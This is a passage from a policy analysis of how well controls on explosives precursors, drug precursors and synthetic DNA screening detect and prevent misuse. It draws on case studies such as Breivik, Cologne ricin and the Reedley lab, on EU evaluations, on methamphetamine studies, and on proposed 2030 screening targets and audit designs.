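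This was only a partial success, because sellers had at least two chances to notice Aldawsari and the alarm came on the later one. He had bought other ingredients two months earlier, and there is no public sign that anyone objected, although those sales may have looked ordinary.

### A customs list in Norway

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a bomb at the government offices in Oslo and then opened fire at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people. More than seven months earlier, Norway's Police Security Service (PST) had received his name on a list of people who had paid a foreign chemical seller.

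The list came from a customs adviser. In the autumn of 2010, customs services had started Global Shield, an international project to monitor trade in chemicals that can be used to make explosives. More than 70 countries attended the opening seminar. Norwegian customs found that one person had imported a monitored chemical from a company abroad. On his own initiative, the adviser then searched the official register of currency transfers for anyone else who had paid that company, and found 41 people, including Breivik.

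According to PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), the service's review of its own conduct, officers received the list on 3 December 2010. That day they looked up the one importer in their intelligence register and found nothing, but they did not look up the 41. For months, no section of the service wanted responsibility for the material. It reached a weapons specialist in the counter-terrorism section on 28 April 2011, shortly before he began ten weeks of leave. Breivik attacked in July. Reuters' *NORWAY* (2012) quotes the chair of the official inquiry, Gjørv, as saying that the plan had been to follow up in August, nine months after the tip.

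PST reconstructed what a prompt search would have found. Of the 41 people, 22 appeared in police registers, 13 legally owned guns, and three had something on file that linked them to explosives. Breivik's file listed two licensed guns and a few minor matters, mostly from the 1990s, and he was not among the people who stood out. PST concluded that neither ordinary handling of the tip nor giving it a much higher priority would realistically have uncovered him.

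This result is discouraging for purchase monitoring because the obvious checks pointed to other people, even though one person in 41 on that list was preparing a mass killing. That base rate is thousands of times higher than the one in the previous section's invented example.

The customs list contained other useful leads, which nobody followed for more than seven months. After the attacks, PST decided to contact 139 people who had dealt with sellers of this kind, 29 of them from the list. Its early work raised concern about 12. Five of the 12 turned out to have an interest in fireworks, and one had bought chemicals for a business. Officers suspected two others of buying chemicals for explosives. Both had been on the list, and police arrested one of them.

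PST had an obvious interest in finding that it could not have prevented the attack, and its review omits a message from customs from the inventory of seven documents connected with Global Shield. In that message, sent three days after the list, customs forwarded further concerns about chemicals arriving by post, including some from the postal service and the civil protection directorate.

The independent 22 July Commission took those concerns more seriously. It found that PST had "weak routines for dealing with tips" and had not connected the various warnings. It concluded that, with better working methods and a broader focus, PST could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks, but it found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted them. This is a fair reading of the evidence, because although the delay was inexcusable, nobody can show that acting sooner would have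 saved lives.

PST thought that a report from a seller would have offered a better chance of detecting Breivik. It already visited exporters to ask about sensitive trade, and it could have asked domestic sellers to report customers who seemed odd. A purchase he made in May 2011 might then have prompted a call to local officers and a visit to his farm, where his activities had become conspicuous. PST considered this chain of events too long to be realistic with the resources it had. Still, the idea fits the Texas case, since a seller who has spoken to a customer knows things that a list of payments doesn't show.

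No control on chemicals would have dealt with Breivik's whole plan, because he killed 69 of his 77 victims on or around Utøya, most of them with guns.

### Online orders in Cologne

In June 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., in Cologne and found the poison ricin in his flat. Prosecutors said the security services first became suspicious when he ordered materials from an online shop in mid-May, according to DW's *Man charged with making biological weapon in Cologne* (2018).

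Accounts differ on who noticed the orders. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that German media credited a tip from the CIA, while other accounts that rely on German security officials credit a British service. In both versions an intelligence agency raised the alarm, and none of these accounts mentions a report from a seller.

The public record also doesn't show how the agency learned of the orders. It might have been monitoring purchases of that kind, or it might already have been watching the man or his contacts. If it was monitoring purchases, the case is evidence that such monitoring can work. But an agency already watching a suspect would probably have seen his orders whether or not anyone controlled the goods.

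German officials also had other reasons to be concerned about the Cologne buyer. They had taken an interest in him six months earlier, when he reported losing his passport, and had later received a tip that he sympathised with the Islamic State group. They could therefore consider his purchases alongside the information already in his file. Norway's security service had nothing on Breivik in its own register and learned little from the customs list.

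The authorities arrested him about four weeks after the orders, quickly enough to prevent an attack, but he had already obtained the materials and, prosecutors said, made some of the toxin. In March 2020 a court in Düsseldorf convicted him of making a biological weapon and preparing an attack, and sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to The National. He admitted building a bomb but denied planning to attack anyone in Germany.

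### A garden hose in Reedley

A building code violation exposed the California laboratory. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, chemicals and thousands of vials, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* (2023). Some labels were in a code that nobody deciphered. KSEE/KGPE (2023) reported that the authorities closed the site the following March, which may be why people often date the discovery to 2023.

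The CDC said the warehouse held at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labelled "Ebola", though the label is not proof of what was in it. The agency did not test unlabelled samples, citing its protocol. According to the journalist Bochen Han, the House committee complained that this made it impossible "to fully assess the potential risks". There is no complete public account of what the building contained.

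Authorities arrested Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, in October 2023 on suspicion of making and distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to federal agencies, KVPR (2023) reported. After a two-week trial in May 2026, a federal court found him guilty on all 12 counts, which included conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said she was surprised that none of the charges concerned the biological material, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). His lawyers have asked for a new trial. That motion is set for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

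The Reedley case is evidence about which agents federal rules cover, and should not be counted as a foiled attack. HIV and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis are not select agents, so people can hold them without registering with the federal program. The office of Rep. Costa, a California congressman, has drawn attention to the limited list and wants Congress to pass a bipartisan bill on illegal laboratories. Canada already requires a licence to work with either organism. A similar law in the United States would not by itself have revealed a laboratory whose owner ignored it, but suppliers could have asked for a licence and prosecutors could have brought a charge that matched the public's main concern.

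ABC30 also reports that authorities have linked Reedley to a laboratory found in a Las Vegas house, so the Reedley discovery may not have exposed everything connected with the business.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who first noticed | Control or chance | What the authorities did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldawsari, 2011 | A supplier and a freight company | Alert staff, apparently acting voluntarily | FBI investigated and made an arrest within weeks | Life sentence; no attack |
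| Breivik, 2011 | A customs adviser | A monitoring project and the adviser's own initiative | PST did not check the list | 77 people killed |
| Cologne, 2018 | A foreign intelligence service | Intelligence work; no known report from a seller | Police made an arrest about four weeks after the orders | Ten-year sentence; no attack, but some toxin already made |
| Reedley, 2022 | A code enforcement officer | Chance | Officials closed the site and prosecuted over test kits | Guilty on 12 counts; sentencing set for December 2026 |

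In at least three of the four cases, alert people took the first step. The companies in Texas made calls that apparently no law required, the Norwegian adviser ran a search without being asked, and Harper went into a building after noticing a hose. Rules can tell such people whom to call and protect them when they do, but it is much harder to make people curious through rules.

Fast follow-up also seems to have mattered, though some of the difference in speed between Texas and Norway reflects the quality of the tips. In the Texas case, the supplier told the FBI who the customer was, what the order was for and why the customer's explanation was open to doubt, so the next step was obvious. The Norwegian list contained 41 names and their payments to a company that traded lawfully, but not what anyone had bought.

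A weak tip may deserve a low priority, but looking up 41 names should not take nine months. PST explained that it had concentrated on people's intentions and paid little attention to what they were acquiring. Paying more attention to purchases would mean keeping information on many people who had bought lawful goods, which would intrude on their privacy and might not work. PST's rules let it hold an unverified entry for four months, so an entry on Breivik made in December would have lapsed in early April, before a visit to his farm might have revealed something. However, the 22 July Commission found that the existing rules already allowed PST to register the tip, and it traced the broader problems mainly to leadership, cooperation and attitudes.

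### The cases nobody hears about

These cases became public through an arrest, an attack or an accident. If a would-be attacker bought something, lost interest and threw it away, there would be no trial or inquiry. Had Breivik given up in the spring of 2011, nobody would have had reason to reopen the customs email. Its list would have looked like more false positives, and PST's decision to ignore it might have seemed sound.

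Attempts that go unnoticed can make the detection rate look much higher than it is. In one hypothetical country, five people try to buy materials for an attack. Police catch four because of their purchases, and the fifth carries out an attack. In a second, 40 people try. Police again catch four and one attacks, but the other 35 fail or give up unnoticed. Newspapers in both countries report four foiled plots and one attack, which suggests a detection rate of 80 percent. The true rate is 80 percent in the first country and 10 percent in the second.

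Known plots probably also overrepresent careless people. Someone who worries a shopkeeper, writes openly about violence or has contacts under surveillance is more likely to end up in court. Controls may look effective because many of the people in the record were relatively easy to catch.

Other omissions could have the opposite effect, making the public record understate what the controls achieve. A supplier may refuse an order, or a police officer may speak informally to a buyer, without any public record. Intelligence services keep many of their successes secret. The Dutch national police unit did not track what came of the reports it passed on, and some of them may have stopped something serious. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

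It is also uncertain how many detected plots would have led to an attack. Aldawsari's lawyers argued that his preparations were too incomplete to count as an attempt. The jury disagreed, but it did not have to decide whether he would have succeeded. Counting every conviction as a prevented attack would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the controls. The detection rate would also be too high if it left out people who were never caught.

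Deterrence is even harder to observe, because people whom the controls discourage from ever placing an order don't appear in a list of cases. Aldawsari became frustrated by a supplier's questions and tried another company. A less determined buyer might have given up, and the supplier would have recorded only a cancelled order. Breivik worried that the authorities would stop him, according to PST, and planned for possible police attention. Fear of detection did not deter him, but it may deter others.

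Even without these biases, the sample would be too small. Police arrested two of the three attackers, excluding the Reedley case, after their purchases drew attention. If the three were a random sample of all such buyers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught this way would run from about 9 percent to 99 percent, so the system could be missing about nine in ten buyers or almost none. The three are also not a random sample, because they are known only through how their cases ended.

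The cases are better evidence about how detection works than about how often it succeeds. They show that a supplier can recognise a dangerous order, and that most of the names in a tip can go unchecked for months. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of attempts, including those nobody noticed. Planned tests of suppliers can provide that number because the testers place the orders themselves.

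## What tests, evaluations and market data show

People who test a supplier know which orders it should have stopped, so they can calculate how often it stops them. But such a test addresses only one of four questions that researchers often confuse, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do suppliers follow the rules? | Inspections of their records and procedures |
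| Do their checks flag the right orders? | Tests in which the testers know the right answer |
| Do reports lead to action? | Records that follow each report to its outcome |
| Does harm fall? | A comparison with what would have happened without the controls |

A supplier could check every order, as the rules require, but use software that misses half of the dangerous ones. Even if it flagged every dangerous order, its reports might go unread. And if every stage works, the controls still may not reduce harm, because people who are turned away may find another way to cause it.

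### The European explosives rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018) contains the main published assessment of the EU's first explosives-precursor rules and sets out their replacement.

The Commission found that some businesses did not know about their duties, some did not carry out checks, and some member states did not inspect systematically, but it gave no percentages. It did not report any test of whether sellers recognised suspicious purchases. It noted a rise in reports but did not say what the police had done with them.

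The Commission reported that the amount of precursors on sale to the public had fallen, and according to a study it had commissioned, the rules were broadly effective in limiting public access. But criminals were still making explosives at home, and the Commission concluded that the existing controls were insufficient.

The attacks of 2015 to 2017 show that the rules, which had applied only since September 2014, did not stop everyone. But the number of attacks, whether high or low, cannot show how many the rules prevented. The finding on compliance is firmer. When many sellers have not heard of a rule, continuing attacks are evidence of how it works when businesses apply it patchily, not of what it could achieve if they all applied it.

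The Commission also consulted the public and received 83 replies, mostly from businesses or their associations. Most respondents thought the rules had cost relatively little and only partially protected the public. Businesses have no obvious reason to understate their costs, so their replies also give grounds to doubt the estimate that reporting cost them €232 million a year.

The Commission expected the new rules to cost businesses €24 million to €83 million a year and public authorities €8 million to €18 million. It expected simpler procedures to save businesses €25 million to €75 million a year. Before counting any effect on crime, the net result could therefore range from a saving of €43 million a year to a cost of €76 million. The Commission put the benefit from less crime, including terrorism, at "potentially up to" €500 million, without making clear whether this was an annual figure.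 It gave no lower limit, which makes this a weak forecast, but the economic case for the new rules depends on it unless the savings are near the top of their range.

The European Commission's evaluation of how the 2019 regulation has performed is late. Article 21 required the Commission to carry it out by 2 February 2026, the date that EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* also lists for that article. *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission's internal security strategy, set out a plan to propose a revised law during 2026. The Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 gave no findings from the evaluation, and the Commission does not appear to have published any by early December.

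When the evaluation appears, it should have better data than the 2018 one, because member states now send the Commission yearly figures on reports, licences and inspections. Those figures could show whether governments enforce the rules and how many reports they receive, but not what the police found when they investigated the reports, unless governments choose to add that.

### The European drug-precursor rules

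The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020) is more useful because it reaches different conclusions about different kinds of chemicals. The work ran from 2017 to 2019 and covered trade within the EU and with other countries.

The Commission concluded that the rules had generally kept the main ingredients of synthetic drugs from leaking out of legal trade. Drug producers had responded by turning to designer precursors, which were not on the lists, so they still got their ingredients. The Commission saw signs that illegal production of one common drug was still rising.

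The Commission found that prevention had not been effective for the secondary chemicals that drug producers also need. Industry trades these chemicals in very large volumes, and illegal producers need only a tiny share. A few careless or corrupt companies could supply the whole illegal market even if nearly all the others obeyed the rules, so a compliance rate of 99 percent may make little difference.

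At the end of 2013, the EU tightened its controls on a chemical that heroin producers seek and began requiring users to register. Monitoring improved, but authorities continued to seize significant amounts of the chemical.

Seizures are a poor measure of success, as the Commission warned, because a rise may mean that customs officers are catching a larger share of the traffic or that the traffic has grown. The Commission therefore also looked at the chemical waste that drug producers dump. Authorities reported 311 dumping sites in 2018, which suggested that the trade was much larger than the seizures indicated.

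Enforcement varied widely between countries in staffing, penalties, how often inspectors visited licence holders, and how many suspicious transactions companies reported. Some of this variation was reasonable, since a country with a small chemical industry and little drug production has less to inspect.

The Commission's weakest conclusion is about value for money. It found no reasonably rigorous way to put a monetary value on the rules' effect on drug supply, yet it wrote that their efficiency was "not in doubt" because costs did not seem excessive and people widely recognised the benefits. These reasons fairly summarise opinion among officials and companies but do not measure efficiency.

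The European Commission proposed its reform in December 2025. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2025) forecasts, based on similar past measures, that the preferred option would substantially reduce trafficking in designer precursors and other unlisted chemicals for two years. This suggests that the lists must keep changing to have a lasting effect. The 2020 evaluation found that adding a substance took 12 to 15 months, often longer than producers needed to come up with a new one.

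The Commission plans to evaluate the new regulation ten years after it begins to apply. The Commission could then detect a two-year dip only if someone had collected data throughout.

### Methamphetamine in the United States

American economists have come closest to measuring whether precursor controls reduce harm. The best-known study, *The War on Drugs* by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009), examines the federal government's May 1995 shutdown of two companies that had been supplying more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States.

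Dobkin and Nicosia compared drug price and purity before and after the closures, using federal records of drugs that agents had bought or seized. They also compared hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests, mainly in California. Policing, the economy and tastes in drugs usually change gradually, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden change just after the closures.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
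|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 percent to 20 percent | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 percent | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 percent | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 percent | Near earlier level within 18 months |
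| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | Not applicable |

The main weakness is the lack of an unaffected market for comparison, because the closures disrupted supply across the country. But the changes were so large, and appeared in so many separate records at the same time, that coincidence is unlikely. This is strong evidence that cutting off precursors can reduce harm to health.

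The closures are equally strong evidence that the effect can fade. Dobkin and Nicosia describe them as probably the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major illegal drug, but the market had largely recovered within 18 months. The closures were still beneficial. If hospital admissions fell by half and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the admissions avoided would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions.

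Other studies suggest that the effect depends on whom the controls reach. In a 2003 study of hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada, James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu found that admissions fell sharply after federal rules that affected large producers, but that rules aimed at small producers had little or no effect.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg studied small methamphetamine producers in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014). States began restricting shop sales of medicines that contain precursors at different times in the mid-2000s, so the economists could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet acted. This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because anything that affected the whole country should show up in both groups. The number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36 percent, but the economists found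 no evidence that people used less of the drug. Other sources of supply presumably made up the difference.

The shop restrictions were a partial success because they reduced the number of small laboratories but not drug use. Having fewer of these laboratories is still worth something, since they cause fires, poison children and contaminate houses.

### From a drug market to rare attacks

It is tempting to apply these results directly to bombs and pathogens, but a large illegal market is a weak guide to rare attacks.

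Methamphetamine supply probably recovered so quickly because the drug has many customers and constant demand. When one supplier closes, the price rises and attracts others. A lone attacker has no comparable market to draw in new suppliers, and may have no contacts and no experience of finding another source. In this respect, controls may do more against lone attackers than the drug studies suggest. Such attackers have more in common with the operators of small laboratories than with large traffickers, and the shop restrictions did reduce the number of small laboratories.

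Other differences suggest that controls would be less useful against attackers than against drug traffickers. Even a four-month interruption in supply hurts traffickers because they lose money, but it only delays an attacker who is willing to wait. Even infrequent failures of a control can also be disastrous. Halving drug-related hospital admissions for a year is a large gain, but if a control stops half of the people seeking a dangerous pathogen, the other half could still cause a catastrophe.

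There are also too few attacks to measure a law's effect reliably. Dobkin and Nicosia could see the effect of the closures because hospitals admitted large numbers of methamphetamine users every month. Suppose a country suffers one attack with home-made explosives every five years on average, and a new law halves that rate. Statisticians would need about 15 years without an attack to reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the possibility that the rate had not changed. Even if the law works as assumed, the chance of 15 attack-free years is only about 22 percent, so the data would usually fail to show that it had worked.

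*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. There were no known cases before suppliers began screening either, so the absence of cases since then cannot show whether screening helps.

Analysts have to use models instead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mostly by making pandemics and other biological incidents less likely. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), an American paper that argues for mandatory screening, predicts broadly similar results in the United States.

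The British figure depends on an assumption about how much screening reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. But screening would still pay for itself if it were only about 29 percent as effective as the model assumes, provided the benefits are proportional to the reduction in risk. The estimate is a good reason to think that screening is worth its modest cost, but it is not evidence that screening has prevented anything.

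### Tests of DNA suppliers and estimates of coverage

In recent years, several groups of researchers, one of them working with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, have tested DNA suppliers with covert purchases, and many of the suppliers failed. The US government has since decided to have NIST test suppliers' screening instead of relying on their own statements.

These tests measure whether checks flag the right orders. Judging the whole market also requires knowing how many suppliers screen orders at all, and the published estimates are hard to compare.

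Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The estimate may be older than it seems, because it could simply be the remainder of the 80 percent of world capacity that the industry consortium's founders claimed in 2009. Zakaria and colleagues, however, could identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 suppliers.

Both estimates could be right, because the first counts orders and the second counts companies. If the ten largest suppliers in a market of 100 fill 80 percent of orders, and only those ten screen, then 80 percent of orders are screened even though 90 percent of suppliers do not screen. The share of orders better measures how much work screening creates for the industry and its customers. The share of suppliers matters more for security, because a malicious buyer does not choose suppliers in proportion to their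 sales.

Which governments matter most also depends on whether the market is measured by sales or by number of suppliers. Hovde and colleagues put the American share of the world DNA synthesis market at 55 percent. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and places 25 percent of them in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. An American law for the whole industry would therefore cover most of the market by sales but only a quarter of the suppliers, though foreign firms that want American customers would have a reason to comply.

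None of these estimates measures how well suppliers screen. A supplier that screens with an outdated database counts the same as one with an excellent system and a trained reviewer. Hovde and colleagues note that the industry has lacked formal oversight to ensure rigorous screening everywhere.

### The targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio's proposed targets for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues repeated these targets in November 2026. Nobody has shown that the industry is close to either.

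If 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and 90 percent of those pass the tests, 72 percent of all suppliers would be screening effectively. That would be a great improvement on the present, but more than a quarter of suppliers would still have no effective check.

Sentinel Bio's case for accepting less than full coverage rests on a model it developed in 2025 with biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. The model follows an imaginary attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up before ordering, a supplier may refuse the order, the police may intervene, or the attacker may try again. According to the IFP essay, going from 10 to 20 percent coverage changes almost nothing in the model, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 to 60 percent, and "nothing magical" happens at exactly 80 percent.

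The model's general pattern is plausible, because attackers can easily avoid scattered checks, whether by chance or on purpose. Its numbers are less certain, because they depend on assumptions about how often attackers give up and how often the police catch them after a report. The model therefore depends heavily on whether reports lead to action, which is the question with the least evidence.

The essay supports its argument about deterrence with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Car theft dropped sharply in American cities that introduced the device, even though very few cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. This is good evidence that uncertainty can deter criminals. But car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up to a serious chance of arrest. Someone who needs to succeed only once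 faces much less total risk, and may also care less about being caught.

### Secrecy and public audit

Much of the evidence that could settle these disputes is not public. Authorities keep suspicious-order reports confidential because most concern innocent customers and a few concern open investigations. According to IFP, researchers have withheld at least three studies of DNA suppliers to avoid revealing specific weaknesses and to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would refuse them.

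Sentinel Bio calls this uncertainty "strategic ambiguity" and includes it among its conditions for success. It opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen, even though such lists would reward responsible companies, because they would also help a malicious buyer choose where to order. A law requiring every supplier in a country to screen would avoid this problem.

The American policy of November 2026 includes a public list of approved suppliers. The list is in tension with this idea, but federally funded researchers need to know where they may buy, and some disclosure is unavoidable when a rule applies to only part of the market. This is another argument for extending the rule to all suppliers, because being listed would then no longer distinguish one company from another.

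Secrecy also has drawbacks. Specialists argued fiercely over the methods of a 2025 study of DNA suppliers. The essay responds that unpublished studies support the 2025 study's general conclusion. Its writers worked on one of those unpublished studies and reviewed evidence from two others, so they are in a position to know, but they also work for an organisation that campaigns for mandatory screening. Readers cannot check their claim. Secrecy can also protect a supplier that failed, or a government that approved it, from embarrassment.

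Suppliers have reason to want more openness. Nearly all the DNA companies and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. Companies could not tell whether they were spending too much or too little compared with their competitors. Published standards and typical test results would help them judge this.

The opioid audits are the best example of what public scrutiny can achieve. The auditors published the Drug Enforcement Administration's failings in detail, and the agency later fixed many of them. There is no sign that the audits helped anyone divert drugs, although that would be hard to detect.

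Sentinel Bio does not oppose audits. IFP points out that independent inspectors already test food producers and drug manufacturers, and calls for organisations that would test DNA suppliers' screening in the same way. Non-profit groups could develop the methods first, and governments could take over or back the work later. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the results to publish.

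A reasonable system would give each supplier its own results and a deadline for fixing faults, and give the regulator every supplier's results. The public would see yearly totals, such as how many suppliers the auditors tested, what share passed, and how many of those that failed later passed a second test. The auditors would keep the names and the test material secret. In a country with only two or three suppliers, even a total could identify the one that failed, so such countries would have to pool their figures.

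Publishing a low pass rate might weaken deterrence for a while. But campaigners for mandatory screening already say publicly that many suppliers fall short, because their case depends on it. Publishing regular totals would give a malicious buyer little new information, and it would let legislators see whether the pass rate was getting closer to 90 percent.
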